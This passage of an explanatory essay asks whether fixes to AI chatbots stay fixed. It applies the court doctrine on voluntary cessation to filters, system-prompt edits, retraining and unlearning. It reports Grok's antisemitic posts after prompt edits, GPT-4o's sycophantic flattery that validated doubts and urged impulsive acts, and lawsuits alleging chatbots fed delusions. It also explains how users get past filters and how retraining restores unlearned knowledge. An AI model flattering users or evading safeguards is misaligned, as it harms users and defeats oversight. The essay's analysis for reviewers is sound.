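The ruling for Fikre was provisional because the case was at an early stage. The justices relied on allegations that the government had not contested and said that different facts might later produce a different result. A developer that loses an early motion can likewise try again with better evidence. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Kavanaugh, wrote separately that the government did not have to reveal classified information to show that the case was moot. A developer might similarly object to revealing trade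 secrets, but courts can let companies file confidential evidence under seal.

### What the defendant's history adds

Judges also look at how the conduct began and why it stopped. Annette Sheely, who is blind, took her son to a Florida clinic for a scan, and the staff would not let her service dog past the main waiting area. She sued under disability laws. The clinic later adopted a written policy that admitted service animals to most areas, and the trial judge found her request for an injunction moot. The Eleventh Circuit reversed that decision after considering at least three factors:

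- whether the conduct was isolated or unintentional, or was a continuing and deliberate practice;
- whether the defendant stopped because of a genuine change of heart, or to avoid the suit;
- whether the defendant admitted liability.

The clinic called Sheely's treatment an isolated incident, but its employees described a policy against animals that its owner had set years earlier. They had enforced it at least three times within a year, once calling the police. The clinic also changed the policy suspiciously late. It had been defending the lawsuit for almost nine months when it replaced its lawyers and hired a consultant to help write new rules, and two days later it asked the judge to end the case. An executive said in a sworn statement that one purpose of the new policy was to "avoid future disputes such as the one at issue". The clinic still denied that it had broken the law and had not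 promised to keep the new policy.

These factors fit human decisions better than software faults. The appeals court treats unintentional conduct as less likely to recur, which makes sense for an employee who misunderstood a rule and now understands it. But a chatbot's dangerous answer is nearly always unintentional, and the company may be unable to prevent another because nobody there chose the first one. A developer should therefore get little credit for showing that it never meant its chatbot to recommend mixing bleach and ammonia, and more for showing that it found out why the chatbot did.

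The timing of a fix is more useful evidence. A company that patches its chatbot within hours of a complaint, before it hears of any lawsuit, looks more sincere than one that waits nine months to patch and asks for dismissal two days later. But a sincere fix may not work, and one written in a few hours may be worse than one that engineers spent months testing. Timing can help a reviewer judge whether the company is likely to keep the fix, but the reviewer should rely on test results to judge whether it works.

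The factor about admitting liability is harder to reconcile with *Fikre*. The Eleventh Circuit reasoned in 2007 that a defendant who denies wrongdoing probably stopped only to avoid losing, and that a dispute about legality remains. Since *Fikre*, a court can still treat a denial as evidence of what the defendant will do, but it should not require an admission from a defendant that has other convincing proof. Even in *Grant*, the justices found it hard to say how much contrition to expect.

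### Whether to trust public bodies more

The arguments could differ if a city health department offered the same chatbot instead of a company, because many federal appeals courts have presumed that public officials who change a policy mean to keep the change. In *Sheely*, the Eleventh Circuit repeated that courts are "more apt to trust public officials than private defendants" and refused to apply that presumption to the clinic because it was a private business.

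Supporters of the presumption say that officials serve the public and have less reason than a business to return to an unlawful practice. Some want to require plaintiffs to show that a government is "virtually certain" to restore its old rule. Davis and Reaves object in *The Point Isn't Moot* that governments have more reason than private defendants to end cases strategically. A government is sued repeatedly over similar policies, so it gains by ending cases that might set an unfavourable precedent and fighting the ones it expects to win.

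Their examples include Florida's prison system, which refused kosher meals to Orthodox Jewish prisoners for almost ten years and won lawsuits brought by several who had no lawyers. When a prisoner with experienced lawyers sued, the prison began serving kosher meals in his unit only and argued that the case was moot. The Eleventh Circuit rejected that argument and ruled against the state. In Massachusetts, a trial judge accepted that a prison had ended a similar case by giving kosher meals only to the prisoner who sued, and the prisoner agreed on appeal that the issue was resolved.

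New York City openly admitted its reasons for changing its gun rule. It had defended the rule for five years and won in two courts, then relaxed it when the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case. According to Davis and Reaves, the city continued to defend the old rule and did not claim to have decided it was wrong. The Supreme Court dismissed the challenge in 2020 without saying that courts should trust governments more.

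Even courts that accepted the presumption limited it. The Eleventh Circuit (2014) revived a federal prisoner's claim over his treatment because officials had not shown that they had unambiguously ended the conduct he challenged. Becket, a religious-liberty law firm, says on its page *Federal Bureau of Investigation v. Fikre* that it filed a brief asking the Supreme Court to hold governments to the same high standard as private citizens. In *Fikre*, the Court said that its standard "holds for governmental defendants no less than for private ones".

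That sentence makes it hard to defend a rule that shifts the burden to the plaintiff. A judge may still find some government changes more convincing than others. A legislature has to vote in public to restore a law it repealed, while a police chief might bring back a facial-recognition tool with an internal email. A better test is how hard the change would be to reverse, and a judge can apply that test to a company too.

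The kosher-meal cases also suggest checking, after an AI incident, whether the developer's fix covers only the person who complained. A developer can sometimes block edits of just one woman's photographs, for example, or switch off cleaning advice only for Dana's employer. Such a fix might end the complainant's request for an injunction while leaving other users exposed, so a reviewer should not close the incident on that basis.

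### How companies have proved that a website was fixed

Suits over websites that blind people cannot use show what courts accept as proof of a software repair. Plaintiffs filed more than 3,000 website accessibility suits in federal court in 2025, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Dismissed as Moot Based on Unrebutted Evidence That Website Is Accessible*. They usually rely on Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act, which covers businesses open to the public. The National Law Review's *ADA Website Accessibility Claim Dismissed as Moot Based on Retailer's Remediation Efforts* (2026) explains that private plaintiffs cannot get damages under Title III, only orders governing future conduct. A company that proves its website is fixed can therefore end the whole federal claim.

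In *Diaz v. The Kroger Co* (2019), a man who could not use Kroger's website properly sued the supermarket company in the Southern District of New York, the federal trial court that covers Manhattan. Kroger answered with a sworn statement from an employee named Whiting, whom The National Law Review identifies as a "Group Product Design Manager". According to the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *New York District Court Addresses Mootness Argument in Website Accessibility Case* (2019), Whiting swore that Kroger had begun work before the suit to meet the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a published technical standard, and that the site now met them. He also swore that he had personally confirmed that every barrier named in the plaintiff's complaints was gone, and that Kroger did not intend to undo the changes. The judge found the claim moot.

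Kroger had also been one of the companies in *Grant*, where sworn statements did not make the case moot. A strict reader of *Grant* could call the 2019 ruling too generous, since Kroger again promised only that it did not intend to go back. The best defence of the ruling is that the judge also had evidence from Whiting, who had checked each fault, and that a company that has rebuilt its website to a published standard has little reason to pay someone to make it inaccessible again.

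*Jones v. Moscot.com, LLC* (2026), in the Southern District of New York, followed a similar course. Clay Lee Jones, who is legally blind and uses software that reads web pages aloud, said he could not buy sunglasses on the website of Moscot, an eyewear company. *Two SDNY Decisions in One Week Show Courts Are Done Messing around* (2026) lists the barriers he alleged, including images without text descriptions, unannounced pop-ups, functions that required a mouse, and broken links. Moscot relied on a sworn declaration, its work with an outside vendor since 2023, and tests of the barriers he had named. Judge J. Paul Oetken dismissed the federal claim as moot in March 2026.

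Jones had filed no declaration or exhibits, a gap the judge emphasised, according to Egan (2026), a lawyer who analysed the ruling. When a defendant disputes the facts that give a court power over a case, it can submit evidence from outside the complaint, and a plaintiff who relies only on the complaint may lose. The ruling did not decide that Moscot had always complied with the law, and it did not bar new suits against the company. Jones could still file an amended complaint, or sue in state court under New York's state and city civil rights laws.

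Other companies have failed with the same argument. In *Angeles v. Grace Products, Inc* (2021), Judge Alison Nathan of the Southern District of New York refused to dismiss a blind customer's suit as moot. Under *Hecht v. Magnanni, Inc* (2022), from the same court, such a suit becomes moot only if the company completely remedies the barrier while the case is pending. The shoe company in that case said it had fixed every alleged violation, but the plaintiff said the problems "persist to this very day". To resolve that disagreement, a judge needs evidence about the website beyond the company's own assurance.

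An agreement to make repairs is a weaker ground for finding a suit moot than completed repairs. *Eleventh Circuit Doesn't Give a Hoot About Prior Settlement Agreements* (Rusie and Raizman) describes a 2018 suit over the website of the restaurant chain Hooters. The company had already promised another plaintiff, in a private settlement, to make the site accessible. The appeals court held that this promise did not make a new plaintiff's suit moot.

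A completed repair can count for more if the company keeps checking it. Achterhof reports that in *Toro v. Medbar Corp.* (2024) a judge found the claims moot after the company removed the barriers and hired a contractor to monitor the site every month. Monitoring matters because a shop constantly adds products, and each new photograph needs a text description. The company in Dana's case would have at least as much reason to keep checking, since it may update the chatbot just as often.

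### Why a chatbot is harder to prove fixed

Anyone who loads a web page can check whether a text description is missing. But a chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question safely one day and dangerously the next without anyone changing it. Users can also phrase a question in more ways than any tester can try. A sworn statement like Whiting's would therefore prove less about Dana's chatbot than it did about Kroger's website.

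| What Kroger's manager swore | What Dana's company could swear | What Dana could reply |
|---|---|---|
| Kroger began work on the accessibility standard before the suit. | We were testing the chatbot's safety before the suit. | Your tests missed the answer that injured me. |
| The website meets the standard today. | The chatbot passes our safety tests today. | You wrote the tests, and a chatbot can pass them while still giving some dangerous answers. |
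| I checked that every barrier in the complaints was gone. | An engineer repeated your employer's question and got a safe answer. | The next answer may be different, or another cleaner may word the question differently. |
| Kroger does not intend to undo the changes. | We do not intend to remove the patch. | The behaviour could return even if you leave the patch in place. |

One safe answer proves little about whether the patch worked. Suppose the patched chatbot still recommends a dangerous mixture once in every 1,000 answers about cleaning. If the answers are independent, an engineer who asks 500 times has about a 61 per cent chance of seeing no dangerous answer (0.999 to the power of 500). If 100,000 cleaners then ask once each, about 100 will receive a dangerous answer. A judge could therefore have good reason to expect a recurrence even if the engineer truthfully swore that 500 tests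 found nothing.

Some AI fixes are more like website repairs. If the company removes its instruction-sheet feature, anyone with an account can confirm that it is gone, and the judge only has to consider whether the company will bring it back. To end Dana's request for an injunction, the company may therefore do better to remove the feature than to retrain the model, even if retraining would make the chatbot safer for everyone else. Her incident would then look more fully resolved in court than it was, because removing the feature leaves the model unchanged.

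Dana can also challenge the company's proof without knowing its plans, an advantage that Already lacked. She or her lawyer can ask the patched chatbot about cleaning products in different ways and save the answers. If it gives even one dangerous recipe after the company swore that it had fixed the problem, that would probably defeat the motion to dismiss. If she files nothing, as Jones did, the judge may accept the company's account without anyone on her side having tested it.

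## How each kind of AI fix can come undone

A developer can undo a fix on purpose, perhaps because customers complain. Judges developed the voluntary cessation doctrine to deal with such deliberate reversals. The original behaviour can also return without the developer intending it, because an update disturbs the fix or someone words a question in a new way.

Dana needs different evidence about each danger. If she fears that the company will switch its filter off, a promise that the company would lose a lot by breaking may reassure her. That promise does little to prevent the problem from returning unintentionally, since the company would break it without meaning to. To judge that danger, she needs to know how the fix works and what could undo it.

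### Filters

An output filter is often a second, smaller model that scores how dangerous each answer is and blocks any answer that scores above a threshold. The company can switch the filter off in minutes. It can also raise the threshold, which users would find harder to notice.

A filter can fail by accident because it recognises only the kinds of answer its makers prepared it for. One built around the words "bleach" and "ammonia" may miss an answer that uses brand names or is in Portuguese. The company might also launch a voice version of the chatbot and forget to connect the filter. Some users will also try to get past the filter, and Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that determined ones can.

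The filter sits outside the model, so the company can keep it when switching models. The company still has to test the filter with the new model, which may phrase the same bad advice in a way the filter doesn't catch.

Outsiders may have only the company's word that a filter exists. After Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025, its account announced that xAI had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that the fact-checking site PolitiFact asked xAI what steps it was taking and got no reply.

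### System-prompt edits: Grok in May and July 2025

A developer, or an employee with access, can edit a system prompt as easily as any other text. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond".

xAI had trouble controlling these edits from early 2025. In February, users found that Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI cofounder said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", Fortune (2025) reported. xAI removed the instruction.

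On 14 May someone changed the prompt again, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about subjects such as baseball. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI called this an "unauthorized modification" that broke its internal policies. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists what the company promised to do:

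- publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code;
- add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review;
- set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

This response was better than February's because it addressed how the prompt could be changed as well as the prompt's wording. But xAI already had a review process in May, and whoever made the edit had got around it. The new checks also did nothing about changes that the company itself approved.

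xAI made such a change over the 4 July weekend. According to Michigan Public, the company told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it had good support for them. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the instruction the same day and took the chatbot offline for a time.

Later that week xAI gave a different explanation, blaming an update containing "deprecated code" (code a developer has stopped relying on but not deleted), according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI said the update ran for 16 hours and added old instructions to Grok's prompt, including one not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. The company said it had deleted those instructions and retested Grok on the posts that had triggered the behavior.

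Both explanations could be true, since the old and new instructions pushed Grok in the same direction, but they call for different fixes. Deleting the sentence added that weekend would have been enough if that edit was the whole cause, but it would not have stopped old code from adding instructions. xAI's explanation also shows a weakness in its promise to publish the prompts, because the public could read the published prompt without seeing what other software added to it.

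xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July, an update it had planned before the incident. The Decoder, a technology news site, found that Grok 4's prompt allowed well-supported "politically incorrect statements", although xAI had just removed that permission from Grok 3. The edit had not carried over to the next model.

On 15 July xAI disclosed another problem, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI edited the prompt again, telling Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on beliefs that earlier versions had stated. Nobody at xAI had undone a fix, but Grok's searches were now turning up publicity about the first incident.

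xAI also reversed itself deliberately that day by bringing back an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Restoring the permission is not the same as restoring the antisemitic posts. Still, if a judge had been deciding that week whether the behaviour could reasonably be expected to recur, xAI would have struggled to rely on its edit of 8 July.

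The New York Times tested the effect of such edits by giving Grok the system prompts that xAI had used at different times and asking each resulting version the same 41 political questions. By 11 July the edits had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, though it still leaned left on subjects such as abortion. A version that xAI offered businesses without these editorial instructions answered much more neutrally.

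The business version matters for Dana because her employer uses a workplace product, and a prompt edit affects only the products that use that prompt. A reviewer should therefore ask for dated copies of all the text that reaches the model in each product, including text that other software adds.

### Retraining

Retraining takes more work than editing a prompt, since the company might have to write several thousand good answers for the model to learn from. But the company can undo the retraining quickly by reloading the weights it saved beforehand, much as OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o.

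Later training can also undo a fix made by retraining. Developers keep training their models after an incident, to improve their coding or their tone, and each round changes the weights again. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 study by Jain and others, which found that further training rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" over them, and a little more training on a related task can bring the hidden abilities back.

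Researchers test whether a repair lasts by training the repaired model further and watching whether the old behaviour returns. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, describes such a test on models repaired to stop producing toxic text, with further training on either 10 toxic examples or 1,000 harmless ones. The test with harmless examples is more relevant to most incidents, because a developer is far more likely to train on ordinary text than on the material it has just tried to remove.

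A fix made by retraining doesn't carry over to a new model that the company trains from scratch. The company can reuse its corrected examples, but someone has to remember to do so. The fix is more likely to survive if the company trains the new model to imitate the repaired model's answers, a method called distillation.

### Whether removed knowledge stays out

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. Developers might use it to remove private data, copyrighted text or knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. It would be a poor fit for Dana's case, because a chatbot with no knowledge of bleach and ammonia could not warn anyone against mixing them.

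In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearning removes knowledge from a model or only hides it. They used standard methods to make a model unlearn facts it knew, such as the years of major twentieth-century events, then retrained it on four fifths of those facts and tested it on the rest. Knowing when one event happened doesn't reveal the date of an unrelated event, so a model that had really lost the remaining dates could not have recovered them through this retraining.

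The retrained models recovered at least 88 per cent of their pre-unlearning accuracy on the facts held back for the test, so most of the knowledge had still been in the weights. Deeb and Roger also warned that an experiment can overstate how well unlearning works if the researchers teach the model new facts and then remove those, instead of removing facts from its original training.

Their retraining used some of the forgotten facts, which a developer would normally avoid. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, studied retraining on data that contains none of them. They started with a model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors and made it unlearn ten of the authors. Then they trained it on one of two harmless sets of questions. One set covered the forgotten authors but never asked for their names, while the other asked for different authors' names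 in questions phrased like the forgotten ones.

The questions with the same phrasing consistently restored more of the forgotten names. In one comparison, a little training on them restored names, while much more training on the questions about the forgotten authors restored none. An earlier study had concluded that similarity of topic mattered most. Yoon and colleagues argue that that study trained on some datasets for more steps than others. When they equalised the steps, most of the difference disappeared. In one of their tests, meaningless filler text restored about as much as text on the forgotten subject.

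This finding makes accidents harder to foresee. A company that had removed some private addresses from its model might know not to train it on those people's records again. It would have less reason to worry about training it on questions about where museums are, though these could be worded the same way. Yoon and colleagues found that rewording the unwanted material in many ways before removing it greatly reduced the problem. But their main experiment used facts the model had learned in a late round of training, so Deeb and Roger's warning applies to it.

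Later removals can partly undo earlier ones too. *CATA* (2026) describes a model that was made to forget several categories, one after another, and partly recovered its accuracy on those removed earlier. A developer that handles removal requests as they arrive could therefore weaken its old fixes each time it makes a new one. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) describes a similar failure in image generators, where training on unrelated concepts brought back a concept that researchers had erased.

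Some companies let customers train a model further on their own data, and *Erase or Hide?* (2025) points out that these customers can restore removed knowledge, intentionally or not. A court deciding whether the developer's conduct will recur might treat the restoration as the customer's act. A reviewer deciding whether the harm has ended should count it regardless of who caused it.

### Methods that held up better

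The most durable results come from models that never learned the unwanted material. O'Brien and colleagues removed documents on a hazardous subject from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (pieces of words) about the removed subject, more than ten times what models repaired after training could withstand.

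These models could still use the missing information when someone gave it to them, for instance through a search tool. Grok 4 had a similar weakness when it found the meme about its predecessor. A web search can bring back information that a developer has removed from the weights, so a chatbot with internet access may need a filter as well.

Shilov and colleagues let a model learn the unwanted subject but confined most of that learning to a small part of the network, which they then deleted. They tested this by removing biology from a model with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia. After the deletion, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to regain its knowledge, compared with 13 million after a standard unlearning method. The method slowed training on general knowledge by 6 per cent. The model was far smaller than commercial ones, so the result may not hold for a large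 chatbot.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that a model's answers are weak evidence of what it has lost. They trained one model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two gave almost identical answers. When they later trained both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster because much of its Korean was still in its weights.

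Training a blank model to imitate one that had unlearned Korean worked better. The new model picked up the wanted abilities but not most of the hidden ones. Another version of the method, which partly scrambles the old weights instead of starting with a blank model, was as durable as training on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80 per cent of the computation.

None of these methods works as a quick patch. O'Brien's and Shilov's teams had to act before or during the original training, and Lee's method takes a large share of the compute needed for a new training run. A developer that announces a durable removal a few days after an incident has probably used a weaker method.

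Some newer methods try to protect an existing model. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a training stage after unlearning. On a model with about 3 billion weights, less of the removed knowledge then returned after both harmful and harmless retraining. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) accept that later training will weaken a removal, so they make it repeatable with little compute. The developer saves the change it made to the weights and applies it again after each update. This often worked in their experiments. It suits cases where the knowledge returns unintentionally, because the developer still wants the fix to last, but it doesn't help if the developer loses interest.

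Results also depend on how hard the researchers tried to undo the fix. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a model can appear to keep the fix after retraining on harmless text, yet recover most of the forgotten content when the retraining includes some of the original material. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retested earlier defences under a range of training settings. All of them failed under some settings, most within tens of training steps. A model from the *Deep Ignorance* project lasted longest but also failed under the most aggressive setting.

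Rosati and colleagues built a defence that makes a model break down when someone tries to retrain it. They also proved that a skilled attacker could undo it, and a broad class of similar defences, by making the model larger. They still think such methods can help prevent accidents. A reviewer can tell whether accidents or attacks are the main concern by asking whether anyone has a reason to undo the fix. Hardly anyone wants a chatbot to give cleaners bad advice, so Dana's company mainly has to guard against accidents. A company that has removed knowledge useful for weapons has to expect attackers.

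### Withdrawn features and retired models

A company usually withdraws a feature by removing a button or blocking another way to reach it. If the company keeps the code, it can restore the feature quickly. Leftover code can also bring a feature back by accident, as xAI's account of a July 2025 update suggests. xAI said the update revived instructions that were no longer meant to be in use. A reviewer should ask whether a company deleted the feature's code or only hid the feature from users.

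Even with the feature withdrawn, Dana's employer could ask the ordinary chatbot for the same instructions. A new model doesn't restore the feature by itself, but companies often add features when they launch a model, and a product manager who never heard of the incident might bring the instruction sheets back.

A company can restart a retired model as long as it keeps the weights. Deleting every copy would be much stronger evidence that the model will not return, but it would also prevent anyone from examining the model to find out what went wrong.

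A model that replaces a retired one may have the same fault if the company trained both on much the same data. It could also learn the fault directly if the company trained it on the old model's answers, a method called distillation, which passes on any bad advice in them.

### Why a developer cannot recall open weights

Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download. A business can then run the model on its own computers without contacting the developer. The download doesn't include the developer's filter or system prompt, so the model runs without them unless the business installs its own versions. O'Brien and colleagues contrast this with closed models, whose developers can monitor and filter inputs and outputs.

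After an incident, the developer can publish corrected weights but can't replace the copies already on other people's computers. The International AI Safety Report, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, says there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". The patch helps only those who hear about it and install it. Writing about AI security generally, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Security Priorities* that cost, distribution and the work of fitting a fix into existing systems can delay or prevent its adoption.

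People can also undo a fix by retraining the corrected version, and Rosati and colleagues write that no known method definitively prevents this. Downloaded copies keep working even after the developer retires the model and removes the file from its website.

Publishing weights does offer some protection against deliberate reversal. A developer can weaken a closed model's fix overnight for every customer, but it can't take back corrected weights that people have already downloaded. Outsiders who keep the weights from before and after the fix can also compare them without relying on the developer's account of what changed.

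If Dana's employer had downloaded the model, the developer could truthfully swear that it had patched the weights on its website while her employer kept using the old file. A court could order the developer to stop distributing the old version or to warn those who had it, but neither order would change the file on her employer's computer. For a model with open weights, the reviewer should ask how many users have installed the patch. If the developer can't say, the reviewer should record the number as unknown.

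The table compares the fixes for a model that the developer runs on its own computers. People who have downloaded the weights can run the model without the developer's filter or prompt, and can retrain it.

| Fix | Who can reverse it, and how fast | What could bring the behaviour back by accident | Does it carry over to the next model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | The developer, in minutes | New wording, another language, or a product that bypasses the filter | Yes, if the developer connects it, but it needs new tests |
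| System-prompt edit | The developer or an employee with access, in minutes | Old code that adds instructions, web search results, or a product with a different prompt | Only if the developer copies it into the new prompt |
| Retraining | The developer, as soon as it can reload saved weights; perhaps customers who can train the model | Later training, or new wording | Not to a model trained from scratch, but possibly to one trained on the repaired model's answers |
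| Removal of knowledge by training | The developer, by reloading saved weights; anyone who can train the model, sometimes within tens of steps | Harmless later training, later removals, or web search results | Not to a model trained from scratch on the same data; distillation can carry it over and strengthen it |
| Withdrawal of a feature | The developer, quickly if it has kept the code | Leftover code, or another feature that does the same thing | Only if the developer leaves the feature out of the new product |
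| Retirement of a model | The developer, for as long as it keeps the weights | A successor with the same fault | No. The successor needs its own tests |

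## Applying the test to OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in April 2025 and published an unusually detailed account of what had gone wrong. It later removed the model from ChatGPT, restored it and removed it again. No court has ruled on whether the rollback made any claim moot, so applying the courts' test requires a hypothetical case.

### How an update made ChatGPT flatter its users

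The fault was sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them excessively. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic model as one that "single-mindedly" pursues human approval. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, about a year after it launched GPT-4o. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

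OpenAI traced the problem to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the developer scores the model's answers and the model becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal could reward flattery.

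The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part".

OpenAI checked the model in four ways before releasing it:

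- It ran the model on fixed sets of questions covering subjects such as maths, coding and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy.
- Its safety tests mostly covered malicious users who wanted help to do harm, along with some sensitive subjects such as suicide and health.
- Expert staff tried the model in conversation. Some said it felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.
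- A small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product. They seemed to like it.

Many users like sycophantic responses, so a test of whether users liked the model could count sycophancy as a success. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The company still gave users' approval more weight than its testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

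### The rollback and OpenAI's promises

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the updated model was too flattering. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly, and on Monday it began to replace the update with the previous version of GPT-4o. The replacement took about 24 hours, so some people had used the flattering version for up to five days.

The company gave its first explanation on 29 April in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Willison (2025) called that post "relatively thin" but compared the longer one of 2 May to a good engineering report on a service outage. In the longer post, OpenAI announced several changes to how it tests and releases models:

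- It would treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to its checks before release and improve its other tests.
- It would give more weight to the judgment of staff who try a model in conversation.
- In some cases, it planned to let volunteers try a model before everyone else.
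- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected people to notice little difference.

These changes address the release process as well as the faulty model. But OpenAI did not say in either post that it would stop training models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had probably amplified the problem.

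### How GPT-4o left ChatGPT, returned and left again

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Some users had become attached to the model, which was known for its "people-pleasing communication style", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

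OpenAI (2026) said it brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers wanted more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". The company said their feedback had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1 per cent of users, or 100,000 in every 100 million, still chose it each day.

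OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that the retirement did not cover every product. Business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o for several more weeks in custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks. OpenAI also kept GPT-4o in its API, the interface other companies use to build its models into their own products.

| Date | What OpenAI did | Where people could still use GPT-4o |
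|---|---|---|
| 27 April 2025 | Edited the system prompt | In ChatGPT, with the faulty update and new instructions |
| 28–29 April 2025 | Rolled back the update | In ChatGPT, in the previous version |
| 7 August 2025 | Removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Through the API |
| Later in August 2025 | Restored it for paying subscribers | In ChatGPT for those subscribers, and through the API |
| 13 February 2026 | Retired it from ordinary ChatGPT use | In some customers' custom GPTs, and through the API |
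| 3 April 2026 | Removed it from those custom GPTs | Through the API |

The return of GPT-4o in August shows how quickly OpenAI could restore a retired model when customers wanted it. It does not show that OpenAI reversed the rollback, because the model that returned was not the April update.

### The lawsuits that name GPT-4o

Few of the people suing over GPT-4o base their claims only on the five days in April. Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* (2025) lists seven suits that two legal organisations filed in California state courts on 6 November 2025 on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. If so, GPT-4o had this fault long before the April update, and the rollback restored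 a version that already had it.

In the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate twelve suits in one court. OpenAI supported coordination, while the plaintiffs in two of the suits opposed it. By 1 December, 33 coordinated suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The two sides still disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product, which would expose OpenAI to strict product liability, or a service. Swift (2026) reported in July, in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, that the litigation could last for years.

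One of the newest suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death after he began to express suicidal thoughts in late March. OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ordinary use of ChatGPT in February, so these conversations probably involved a later model. The allegations are unproven, but if they are true, retiring GPT-4o did not end the kind of harm that the earlier plaintiffs describe.

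A related federal case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, more than three months after the rollback. Emily Lyons, who represents his estate, alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions, and her law firm, Hagens Berman, identifies the model as GPT-4o. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss or pause her suit because the mother's estate was already suing in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. His ruling addressed whether the two suits could run at once and did not decide whether OpenAI had fixed anything.

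Eight state attorneys general also announced separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states cite the sycophancy of some OpenAI models as evidence that the company manipulates users and makes them dependent. With Florida's suit from June, similar claims are now before courts in nine states.

The voluntary cessation doctrine would probably matter little in these suits. Most are in state courts, which have their own mootness rules. Lyons is in federal court, but the rollback cannot moot a claim for damages over a death. She also brings a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law (Daily Journal, 2026), which allows injunctions. But her client is a dead man's estate, and ChatGPT can no longer endanger him, so she would have trouble showing the personal future threat that federal courts require for an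 injunction.

### A hypothetical suit over the April update

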